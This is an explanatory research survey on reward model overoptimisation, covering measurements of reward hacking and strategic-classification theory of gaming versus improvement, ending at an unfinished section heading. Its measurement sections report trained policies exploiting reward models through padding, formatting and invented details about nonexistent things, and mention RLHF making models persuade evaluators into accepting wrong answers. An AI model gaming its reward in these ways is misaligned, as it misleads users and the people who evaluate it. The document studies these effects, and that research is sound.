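Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how the true reward changes as a policy responds to a fixed reward model. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

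The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the score from the small reward model mostly kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the true reward with two simple curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, the $a$ term represents the early gain and the $b$ term represents the damage that builds up as the policy moves further away. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

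Random noise in the reward model could not by itself explain the fall in true reward. If the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score would always raise the true reward, though by less than it raised the score. The fall therefore points to other errors, such as features that the reward model increasingly overrates as the policy moves away from familiar text.

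These experiments used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty by default. Adding the penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true reward. Its effect was like that of stopping training earlier. This suggests that the penalty changed how far the policy moved from its starting point and did little to steer it towards honest responses. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

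Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between score and true reward was nearly identical. If policies were skilful strategic agents, we might have expected the larger one to exploit the reward model sooner or more thoroughly. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also say that their systems were not powerful enough for what they call adversarial Goodhart effects, and that stronger models might break the pattern.

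The gold model was an imperfect substitute for people, so the experiments leave out any gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they want. Gao and colleagues expect their method to underestimate overoptimisation.

### Why does the true reward turn down?

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, where they could compute everything exactly. They paired true rewards with substitutes of varying similarity, then optimised policies for the substitutes with increasing intensity. The true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This figure depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models, but it shows that the effect is common, though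 not inevitable.

They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Inside the solid, moving in the direction of the substitute reward also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

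For example, suppose an answer can contain an amount $x$ of useful information and an amount $y$ of padding, with a word limit that requires $x + y \le 1$. The true reward is $x$, but the reward model's score is $x + 2y$. The policy starts at $x = y = 0.1$ and always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest.

At first there is room for more information and more padding, and $x$ rises to about 0.37 by the time the answer reaches the word limit. After that, the score can rise only if padding replaces information, and the path ends at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. The true reward rises from 0.1 to about 0.37 and then falls to zero, even though the score rises throughout and the reward model never changes.

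This also explains why the drop is more likely when the two rewards point in very different directions, and why it tends to come late. Karwowski and colleagues used the geometry to work out when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, their rule guarantees that the true reward never falls, and it prevented every drop in their experiments. But the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within that angle could start to fall, so on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment.

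### What do recent measurements show?

Newer experiments relate the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the true rewards of the possible responses follow a normal distribution. They proved that, with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

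$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

When $K$ is smaller than $\ln M$, further optimisation still helps. Beyond that point, the data allows no more gain, and extra optimisation mostly exploits errors. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the gain slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. For the smallest trained model, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which is right. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. These tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed reference policy. Whether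 the formula also holds for policies trained by reinforcement learning is still an open question.

Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies using models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. They built one reward model on each family, trained both on the same pool of comparisons, and matched their accuracy on new pairs at 79.8%. Two larger reward models supplied the true reward, and language models from other families checked it. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score had no corresponding gain in true reward.

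The true reward mostly levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. In one closely followed run, the share of the learned reward's gain that the true reward did not match was 7% after 50 steps and 39% after 600. So the early gain was mostly improvement, and nearly all of the later gain was reward hacking.

Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the KL penalty. They report a decline of 0.067 in an exploratory run with $\beta$ at 0.001, and of at most 0.007 in single runs at 0.01 and 0.05. That fits a manipulation cost, but the evidence is thin. In the main runs $\beta$ was 0.005, and the policies ended at a KL divergence of 112 to 261 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) from where they started. The penalty was therefore roughly 0.6 to 1.3 standard deviations of reward, and the policies still exploited the reward model.

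The clearest sign that policies respond to the particular rule they face comes from two sets of test questions. The first contained ordinary factual questions, and the second contained questions about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things, where the honest answer was that the policy couldn't verify them.

| Policy | Reward model in training | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
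|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama model gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and policies trained against it mostly explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. The same starting policy developed opposite faults under two equally accurate reward models. The theory predicts this of an agent that best-responds to a rule, so we can't tell from a reward model's accuracy which faults a policy will learn from it.

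However, these small policies behaved like agents that had learned what scores well, and they showed no sign of having identified who or what was scoring them. A policy from the same family as its reward model started with scores about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but further training did not make it exploit that reward model any more than it exploited a reward model from the other family. Wang, Du and colleagues also found no responses that addressed the grader, and very little self-praise.

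### Which features did policies exploit first?

According to the earlier survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, reward hacking most often targets surface features such as length, flattery and formatting. The order in which policies start exploiting these features is harder to establish, because most studies compare only the beginning and end of training.

Some of the best evidence concerns response length. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the average response of a policy trained against a frozen reward model grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. In a matching run that kept updating the reward model, the average grew only from 553 to 648 tokens. In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments, length accounted for between 14% and 30% of the unearned score. The share was largest for Qwen policies trained against the Llama reward model, whose responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

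The effect of formatting was measured by removing it from responses, leaving the words unchanged, and scoring the responses again. For Qwen policies with the Qwen reward model, formatting explained 35% of the unearned score at the end of training. The figure was negative at step 100, so these policies learned to exploit formatting later in the run. With the Llama reward model, formatting never explained more than 4%, and lists of outside resources mattered slightly more.

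Formatting also increased in three public model series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, when their developers trained them on preferences. It then stayed level in the final stage, which used checkable rewards and no reward model.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. Wang, Du and colleagues found that their reward models gave about the same score whether or not a response went along with a user's wrong suggestion. Training made the policies no more likely to agree with such suggestions, which is consistent with best-responding, since agreeing earned no extra reward. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either length or flattery alone also increased the other. If that result is general, a policy can pick up habits that its reward model never directly favoured, so a list of what the reward model favours would not fully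 predict what the policy learns.

Some of the added length is useful content rather than gaming. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that such content explains part of the link between length and reward, and that the link flattens beyond about 100 tokens. A response that grows from 50 words to 100 may have become more helpful, but we can't tell from its length alone.

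## What separates gaming a reward model from improving?

To tell whether a longer response is better or just padded, we need to know how the extra words affected its quality. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) similarly distinguishes gaming from improvement by whether a change causes a better outcome, and uses this distinction to explain why good incentives are hard to design.

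### Adaptation as an intervention

Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Suppose contributions and engineering skill go together in the company's data. This may be because skilled engineers contribute more, or because contributing makes people more skilled. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to their direct effects, the first is skill → contributions and the second is contributions → skill. The data can look the same in both cases, but if applicants learn that contributions count and start making more of them, their skill rises only in the second.

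Each variable in such a graph has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, setting an applicant's contributions to 50 changes the variables downstream of contributions but not those upstream.

Miller and colleagues treat a person's response to a classifier $f$ as an intervention. Someone with features $x$ moves to the best response $\Delta(x, f)$. The counterfactual label is the true quality that this same person would have with the new features, given that they started with the old ones. The improvement that a classifier induces is the average change in true quality:

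$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{X := \Delta(X, f)}\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Here $Y$ is the original quality and $Y_{X := \Delta(X, f)}$ is the counterfactual label. By this definition, the classifier incentivizes improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise.

For a policy, the corresponding quantity is the average true reward of the trained policy minus that of the reference policy. In one respect, this is easier to measure than the equivalent for people, because a developer can run both policies on the same prompts, while nobody can observe how skilled an applicant would have become under a different hiring rule. The main difficulty is measuring the true reward.

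The measure is also coarse. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, roughly half of the gain in score had no matching gain in true reward, but the true reward still rose, so their reward models incentivized improvement by this definition. Miller and colleagues also define the measure for people with particular features. For a policy, this would mean computing it for each prompt, but a single response can still contain both improvement and gaming.

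*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its improvement model with the older gaming model. When a person moves from $x$ to $x'$, the decision on $x'$ is compared with the correct label of $x$ in the gaming model and with the correct label of $x'$ in the improvement model. Reward models fit the improvement model better because a policy's response has no earlier label to compare with.

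People can still game a classifier by moving to a point that it wrongly accepts. Attias and colleagues construct a case where half the population can move anywhere. If the classifier wrongly accepts even one point and those people all move there, at least half of its decisions are wrong. Similarly, a policy can shift toward a kind of response that the reward model overrates.

### Which features of a response are causal?

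A feature of a response is causal if changing only that feature would change the true reward. This often depends on the prompt and the rest of the response.

| Feature | Where more of it can raise quality | Where it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An explanation of how mortgages work | The name of Australia's capital |
| Citations | A disputed claim, with a source that supports it | The same claim, with a source about something else |
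| Confident tone | A correct answer buried in needless hedging | A guess |
| Worked derivation | A hard sum, with the steps before the answer | A wrong answer already given, with steps added afterwards |

Confident tone is an example of an effect that people can easily mistake for a cause. Writers who know a subject tend to write firmly about it, so knowledge causes the tone. A reward model can learn to treat the tone as a sign of knowledge, but a policy can adopt the tone without gaining knowledge.

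A derivation can make a language model's answer correct only if it comes before the answer, because the model produces text from left to right and bases the answer on what it has already written. A reader might still use steps written afterwards to find a mistake. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test set of 1,203 pairs, each matching a good response with a hacked one. Its categories include responses that leave out required reasoning and polished writing that hides errors, so a response can look carefully argued when it isn't.

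The best evidence comes from *Search Arena* (2025), which analyses people's choices between answers from language models that can search the web. In a statistical model of those choices, the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. These choices would provide almost no signal for training a reward model to distinguish the two.

Researchers who compared answers about scientific literature for *SciArena* (2025) were more discriminating, and clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for length and content. A response with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while an equal lead in the diversity of sources raised its chance by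 1.8 points.

These are correlations with people's choices, and people can choose badly, but they show that the same feature can help a response with one group of judges and hurt it with another. All four language models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges preferred diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did, though the models had no access to the sources.

A fixed list of good features is unreliable because whether a feature is good depends on the prompt. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recipe, which is helpful if the question is about cooking but not if it is about history.

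### When rewarding a non-causal feature still works

A designer cannot detect bad incentives just by checking whether a rule uses non-causal features. Miller and colleagues show this with an example in which $X$ is a causal feature, quality is $Y = X + \text{noise}$, and $Z = Y + \text{noise}$ is a symptom of quality. Changing $Z$ directly does not affect $Y$, but the rule scores people on $Z$ alone, so $f(z) = z$.

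An agent can raise $X$ by $a$ and $Z$ by $b$, at a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_{11}a^2 + 2C_{12}ab + C_{22}b^2\right), \qquad C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2 = 1.$$

The agent gains $b$ in score, so it chooses $a$ and $b$ to make $b$ minus the cost as large as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$C_{11}a + C_{12}b = 0, \qquad C_{12}a + C_{22}b = 1,$$

and the solution is $a = -C_{12}$ and $b = C_{11}$. Quality rises by exactly as much as $X$ does, so $I(f) = -C_{12}$.

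| $C_{11}$ | $C_{22}$ | $C_{12}$ | Change in $X$ | Change in $Z$ | Improvement $I(f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.5 |

In the first row, raising $Z$ by 1.25 alone would cost 0.78, but raising it together with $X$ costs only 0.63. The agent improves because getting the score that way costs less. In the last row, each change makes the other more costly, and the agent lets quality fall. The word limit in the earlier padding example has the same effect. All three rows have the same graph and rule, and differ only in their costs.

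*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) describes another way a non-causal feature can work as an incentive. In its model, raising quality also raises the symptoms of quality. Suppose one unit of quality adds $\alpha$ units to the symptom, and working on either has the same quadratic cost. If an agent is rewarded only for the symptom, work on quality makes up a share $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$ of its total cost, which is 90% when $\alpha$ is 3 and 1% when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Recommendation letters may work well because the easiest way for a student to get a better letter is often to do better research.

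A rule that predicts accurately before anyone responds to it can also fail as an incentive. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, study people who put their effort into whichever feature gives the most score per unit of cost. Suppose a lender's rule gives 2 points for each unit of debt repaid, which costs 1, and 1 point for moving balances between credit cards, which costs 0.2. Applicants will move balances, because that earns 5 points per unit of cost and repaying debt earns 2.

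The same reasoning applies to citations under the KL penalty. Suppose a reward model adds 0.29 points for a supporting citation and 0.27 for an irrelevant one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of a response with a supporting citation, relative to an otherwise equal response without one, by about 18. It multiplies the odds for an irrelevant citation by about 15. If the reference policy picked irrelevant sources three times as often as relevant ones, the trained policy would still pick them about 2.5 times as often. The reward increases the number of citations, but their usefulness depends mostly on the reference policy.

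A designer has to consider both how hard each feature is to change and whether it causes the outcome being scored. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) studies classifiers that use only causal features. This approach can remove a feature that is only a symptom of the outcome but still encourages improvement.

### Why do good incentives require causal knowledge?

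Miller and colleagues proved that anyone with a solver for incentive problems could use it to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. Such a solver takes data on features and quality, along with the agents' cost function, and returns a rule with positive improvement, or reports failure if no such rule exists.

The proof starts from a graph that shows which variables are directly linked, but not the direction of each link. For the link between contributions and skill, we construct an incentive problem in which skill is the quality of interest, changing contributions takes no effort, and any other change takes more effort than the best score is worth. Agents will therefore change only their contributions, if they change anything.

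If contributions cause skill, some change in contributions raises skill, and a rule can reward exactly that change, so the solver must return a rule. If skill causes contributions, the graph has no loops, so no change in contributions can affect skill and the solver must report failure. Each call therefore determines the direction of one link, and a graph with 12 links takes 12 calls.

Observational data often can't show which of two variables causes the other. If A and B follow a joint normal distribution, "A causes B" and "B causes A" fit the data equally well, however large the sample. A solver that always found the right direction would need other information, such as an experiment or an assumption about how the world works.

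The proof assumes that every cause can raise the average of its effect. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a broad family of models, but they also give an exception. If $Y = \varepsilon X$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with an average of zero, then $X$ affects how widely $Y$ varies but not its average. A bolder style of guessing might have this effect, making some answers much better and others much worse. No rule could then raise average quality through $X$, even though $X$ is a cause of quality.

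Miller and colleagues say that their results "are not hardness results per se". The results show that a general method for designing good incentives has to find causes, not that finding causes is infeasible. The proof needs a solver that handles every problem it receives, including ones with artificial costs, so a designer may still find one good rule through common sense or luck. Podimata describes designing good incentives as equivalent to identifying the causal model, but the theorem proves only that a solver would reveal the arrows in the causal graph. Yan and colleagues found that in one case, with linear effects and linear costs, a designer can find the best trade-offs between accuracy and improvement without recovering the graph.

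Reward models have a somewhat different problem. The text clearly influences the preference, because a response exists before anyone judges it, but it is unclear which of many correlated features made people choose the response and whether that feature made it better. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not settle either question.

### Does the KL penalty make gaming expensive?

Several earlier papers avoided the causal problem by assuming that costs follow quality. Milli and colleagues' work on social burden is one of them. Miller and colleagues call such a cost function outcome-monotonic and define it by two conditions:

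1. A change costs nothing if it leaves expected quality the same or lowers it, and costs something if it raises expected quality.
2. Of two changes, the one that leads to higher expected quality costs more.

Constructing an outcome-monotonic cost function from data requires solving a causal problem. To find the direction of the link between contributions and skill, we can construct such a function for a problem where only contributions can change and skill is the quality. Contributions cause skill if some change has a positive cost, but not if every change has zero cost. Their paper applies this argument to every link in a graph in Proposition 5.1, under the same assumption as before.

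Miller and colleagues consider a model where quality is a weighted sum of some causal features plus noise, and other features have no effect on it. In this model, a single cost function can show which features are causal and whether each one raises or lowers quality. It is enough to look up the cost of raising each feature by one unit and of lowering it by one unit, which takes 20 lookups for 10 features.

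The KL penalty isn't outcome-monotonic. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better answer 5% of the time and a padded, worse answer 5% of the time. The KL penalty is $\beta \ln 20$, or about $3\beta$, whether a policy always gives the better answer or always gives the padded one. An outcome-monotonic cost would be positive for the better answer and zero for the padded one. If the reference policy gave the padded answer only 0.1% of the time, the KL penalty for always giving it would be about $6.9\beta$, more than twice the penalty for the better answer.

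The theorems that assume outcome-monotonic costs therefore don't carry over to policies without further work. This may not be bad for developers, who wouldn't want gaming to have no cost. They would prefer a high cost for gaming and a low cost for improvement, but designing such a cost function would again require knowing which changes improve a response.

The KL penalty doesn't require such knowledge, and it can still favour improvement if good responses are common under the reference policy and gaming ones are rare. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen examples before reinforcement learning might help create these conditions.

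### Learning causes by watching people respond

The data in Miller and colleagues' problem came from people who weren't responding to the designer's rule. A designer who can publish several rules and observe what people do has more information. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) point out in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that each published rule is itself an intervention.

One method for finding the rule that most improves outcomes measures the average outcome when no feature earns a reward, then rewards one feature at a time and records how much the average changes. In the linear model the method assumes, these changes are the right weights for the final rule, up to a common scale. With $d$ visible features, this takes $d+1$ rounds, and the designer doesn't need to know what actions people can take or which important features are hidden.

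Their example is a car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence. Only the licence and careful driving make accidents less costly, and the insurer can't see careful driving. With the effect sizes they use, the method would give the following results.

| Feature rewarded | How customers respond | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | They buy a new car and drive more carefully to protect it | +2 |
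| Driving a minivan | They do nothing that affects safety | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | They learn to ride, but drive more recklessly | −1 |

The best rule for safety rewards car ownership, a non-causal feature, and penalises the licence, a causal one, with the reward weighted twice as heavily as the penalty. A designer who knew only the causal effect of each visible feature would have rewarded the licence and made the roads more dangerous.

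Shavit and colleagues can also recover the causal effects themselves, but only if all the causal features are visible and people can change them in enough different ways. Their method also makes decisions less accurate while the designer is experimenting, and the designer has to wait for each round's outcomes.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that a designer may learn which features cause the outcome just by retraining. In its example, both a student's school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success at university in past data. If admissions reward expensive cars, families rent them for the visit. The link between cars and success then weakens, so the next regression puts less weight on cars.

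This works only for features that people change. Suppose two features start at zero for everyone and have true weights of 1 and 2, and the first rule favours the feature with a weight of 1. Everyone invests in that feature, and a regression that breaks ties by choosing the smallest weights estimates the weights as (1, 0). People then keep investing in the first feature, and the designer never discovers that the second matters twice as much. Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by breaking ties in favour of untested features, so that people eventually try them all.

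The changes also have to be real. A student who cheats on an exam raises the score without learning anything, so we can't tell from the result whether mastering the material would have helped.

### Could policy training runs serve as experiments?

A developer could train several copies of a reference policy, each with a reward for a different feature, and compare their true rewards. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, provide a useful test of what such runs would reveal. They use the published rule as an instrument, a source of variation that helps to separate cause from correlation. A valid instrument must meet three conditions:

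- It changes the features that the designer observes.
- It affects the outcome only through those features.
- It is independent of people's hidden characteristics.

Training runs easily meet the first condition if the reward is strong enough, since policies learn to produce what scores well. They can also meet the third condition more cleanly than experiments on people can, because every run can start from the same policy and use the same prompts, so the starting agents don't differ.

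The second condition is the problem, because a policy rewarded for length may also repeat itself, add examples or become more flattering. In an experiment mentioned earlier, training a policy to exploit length also increased flattery. If the true reward falls after such a run, the developer knows that rewarding length was harmful but can't tell whether the length itself caused the harm.

Shavit and colleagues' method for improving outcomes requires knowing the effect of each reward, but not the hidden changes that produce it. A developer could similarly use training runs to choose between rewards without knowing which features are causal. But the method assumes that effects are linear, and a policy's true reward can rise early in training and fall later. A short run with a weak reward for length might show an improvement that a longer run would reverse.

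Experiments of this kind also need a trustworthy measure of the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accept wrong answers more often. If a policy has learned to persuade the people who measure its true reward, gaming will look like improvement in the results. As with Bechavod and colleagues' untested features, a run provides no evidence about kinds of response that the policy never produces.

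A language model can rewrite a response to change one attribute. This allows a more direct experiment than is possible with applicants, since nobody can change only how much a student studied. Reber and colleagues use such rewrites to measure how much an attribute affects a reward model's score. Simply comparing scores before and after a rewrite can mislead, because the rewriting model also makes other changes, such as correcting typos.

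Their solution is to rewrite each response twice. To measure the effect of positive sentiment, for example, they take a positive response, rewrite it to be negative, and then rewrite the result to be positive again. They compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so unintended changes such as corrected typos appear in both and cancel out. This gives the right average effect if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of sentiment.

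This measures an attribute's effect on the score, which may differ from its effect on quality. A developer could show the same pairs to careful human judges and look for attributes that raise the score but not the judges' assessment. A policy could game the reward model through those attributes, but a developer still needs training runs to find out how often it would.

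## Should a reward model use only the features that cause quality?

A developer who finds an attribute that raises a reward model's score but not the judges' assessment would naturally try to stop the score from depending on it. Doing this for every such attribute would leave a reward model that uses only causal features. Theorists have worked out when a classifier that uses only causal features is the best choice, and several groups have tried to train similar reward models.

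### When are causal features enough?

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* analyses a model in which a hidden characteristic of each person affects both the outcome and a spurious feature, meaning a feature that helps to predict the outcome without causing it. Suppose a borrower repays a loan if

$$s + 2u \ge 5,$$

where $s$ is the borrower's savings and $u$ is 1 for people whose relatives would help them out and 0 for everyone else. The lender can't see $u$, but it can see the borrower's address, which correlates with $u$. Savings are a causal feature. The address is spurious, because moving to a better street doesn't give anyone richer relatives.

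People with savings of at least 5 always repay, and people with less than 3 never do. Between 3 and 5, repayment depends on the relatives. This range is the ambiguous region, the set of causal feature values for which the hidden characteristic can change the outcome.

Now suppose the lender ignores the address and requires savings of 5, and each extra unit of savings costs the borrower 1. A borrower's budget is the most they will spend to get the loan, which is what the loan is worth to them.

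| Budget | Who saves up to reach 5 | The lender's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who start at 4 or more | Rejects some people between 3 and 4 who would have repaid |
| 2 | People who start at 3 or more | None |
| 4 | People who start at 1 or more | None |

With a budget of 4, people who start between 1 and 3 also get loans. They would have defaulted before, but with savings of 5 they repay. The lender asks for more than many applicants need, as the school did with its cut-off of 79, but here the extra effort makes people better borrowers. If the lender also counted a good address in an applicant's favor, some people would move house instead of saving, and those without helpful relatives would default.

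The paper proves that a causal classifier with zero error after people respond exists in general, and that it keeps working for every budget above some finite threshold. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden characteristic together fully determine the outcome.
- Each causal feature has a direction in which more of it never hurts, whatever the hidden characteristic, and its effect has no sudden jumps.
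- A change of limited size in the causal features can take anyone from the ambiguous region to certain success.
- The cost of a change is the distance moved.

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy for a language model. A policy can often make an arithmetic answer more reliable by working through the steps first. But if a prompt requires a fact that the policy never learned, effort can't supply it. The policy could answer "I don't know", but this helps only if the reward model gives credit for it.

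Simulations in the same paper used one causal and one spurious feature, and searched for the linear classifier that made the fewest mistakes after people responded. With a small budget, the best classifier still gave some weight to the spurious feature. As the budget grew, that weight shrank and eventually reached zero.

Another simulation tuned each classifier for one budget and then gave people a larger budget. The causal classifier stayed optimal, while the one that also used the spurious feature made more mistakes. The simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these results illustrate the theorem but don't test how real people or policies behave.

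### What does a causal classifier give up?

The zero-error result fails if the hidden characteristic affects repayment at every level of saving, so that no amount of saving makes repayment certain. The classifier then has to estimate the probability of repayment. Its average loss after people respond has three parts: the randomness of the outcome, the loss from missing information, and transfer error, which comes from relying on a relationship in the old data that no longer holds.

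A causal classifier that fits the old data as well as possible has no transfer error, because saving more doesn't change how savings affect repayment. But it misses what the address would have revealed about the relatives. That loss can't exceed the entropy of the hidden characteristic, a measure of how uncertain it is. With two equally common types of people, the limit is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

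A classifier that uses every feature misses less information, but its transfer error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose it learns from old data to predict a 99% chance of repayment for everyone at a good address, and then so many other people move there that only 50% of residents repay. Its average log loss is 2.3, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. If it had predicted a 99.99% chance, its loss would be 4.6.

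*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* credits Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) with distinguishing two kinds of distribution shift. Gaming changes only the distribution of features under a causal classifier, but under other classifiers it also changes how features relate to outcomes.

A lender who anticipates applicants' responses can also leave them better off on average, if their true quality can change and if people who wrongly get a loan later suffer by losing their home. Milli and colleagues showed that designers who anticipate gaming impose a burden on qualified people, but they assumed that nobody's true quality changes. A policy isn't harmed later by a reward it wrongly receives, so only the results about accuracy apply to reward models.

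These results favour causal features when the designer can't predict how agents will respond and the agents have strong incentives. Developers who train a policy hard against a fixed reward model are in much the same position. However, the theory assumes the designer knows which features are causal, and its main measure of a rule is accuracy. A non-causal feature can still be useful as an incentive, as car ownership was in the insurance example from Shavit and colleagues.

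### Training on rewritten answers

Crome is a training method that doesn't need a list of spurious features. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the opposite end, by asking a language model what makes an answer good. The method has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the causal attributes for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
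2. The same model rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one attribute, while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite and its original form a causal pair, with the better version labelled as preferred.
3. Crome takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question. It labels each of these neutral pairs as a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.
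5. The final reward model trains on the original preferences and the new pairs together.

For example, suppose one answer explains how mortgages work and a rewritten version leaves out interest. The complete answer is better but also longer, so this pair alone could train the reward model to favor longer answers. If the same two answers are paired with a question about volcanoes, both are useless, but one is still longer. Labelling them as a tie trains the reward model not to reward length alone.

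For a tied pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

This is smallest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by two points. A possible weakness is that the reward model learns to ignore length only when both answers are off topic, and still rewards it in relevant answers.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The mortgage example violates this assumption, and the neutral pairs are partly meant to handle such cases.

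The table compares Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method by Liu and colleagues that pairs prompts with responses written for other prompts. It shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed set of response pairs, for reward models that score each response separately.

| Base model | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
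| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Accuracy on safety questions rose by 6 to 11 points over RRM, but accuracy on hard chat questions fell for two of the three base models. A different design, which takes both responses as input together, improved on RRM by an average of 5.3 points with Gemma-2-9B.

Another test set, reWordBench, contains responses that have been altered without changing their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With Gemma-2-9B, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM, so most of the fragility remained.

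Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of $n$ responses from Gemma-2-9B. With $n = 32$, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better than RRM's on 45% of prompts, worse on 22%, and tied on the rest. Crome's picks were also more often correct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers did not train a policy in these experiments.

Miller and colleagues showed that a general method for designing good incentives needs a source of causal knowledge. Crome gets this knowledge by having a language model list what makes an answer good, so it inherits any mistakes in those lists. Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench when a smaller open model wrote the lists and the rewrites.

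### Splitting the reward model's representation

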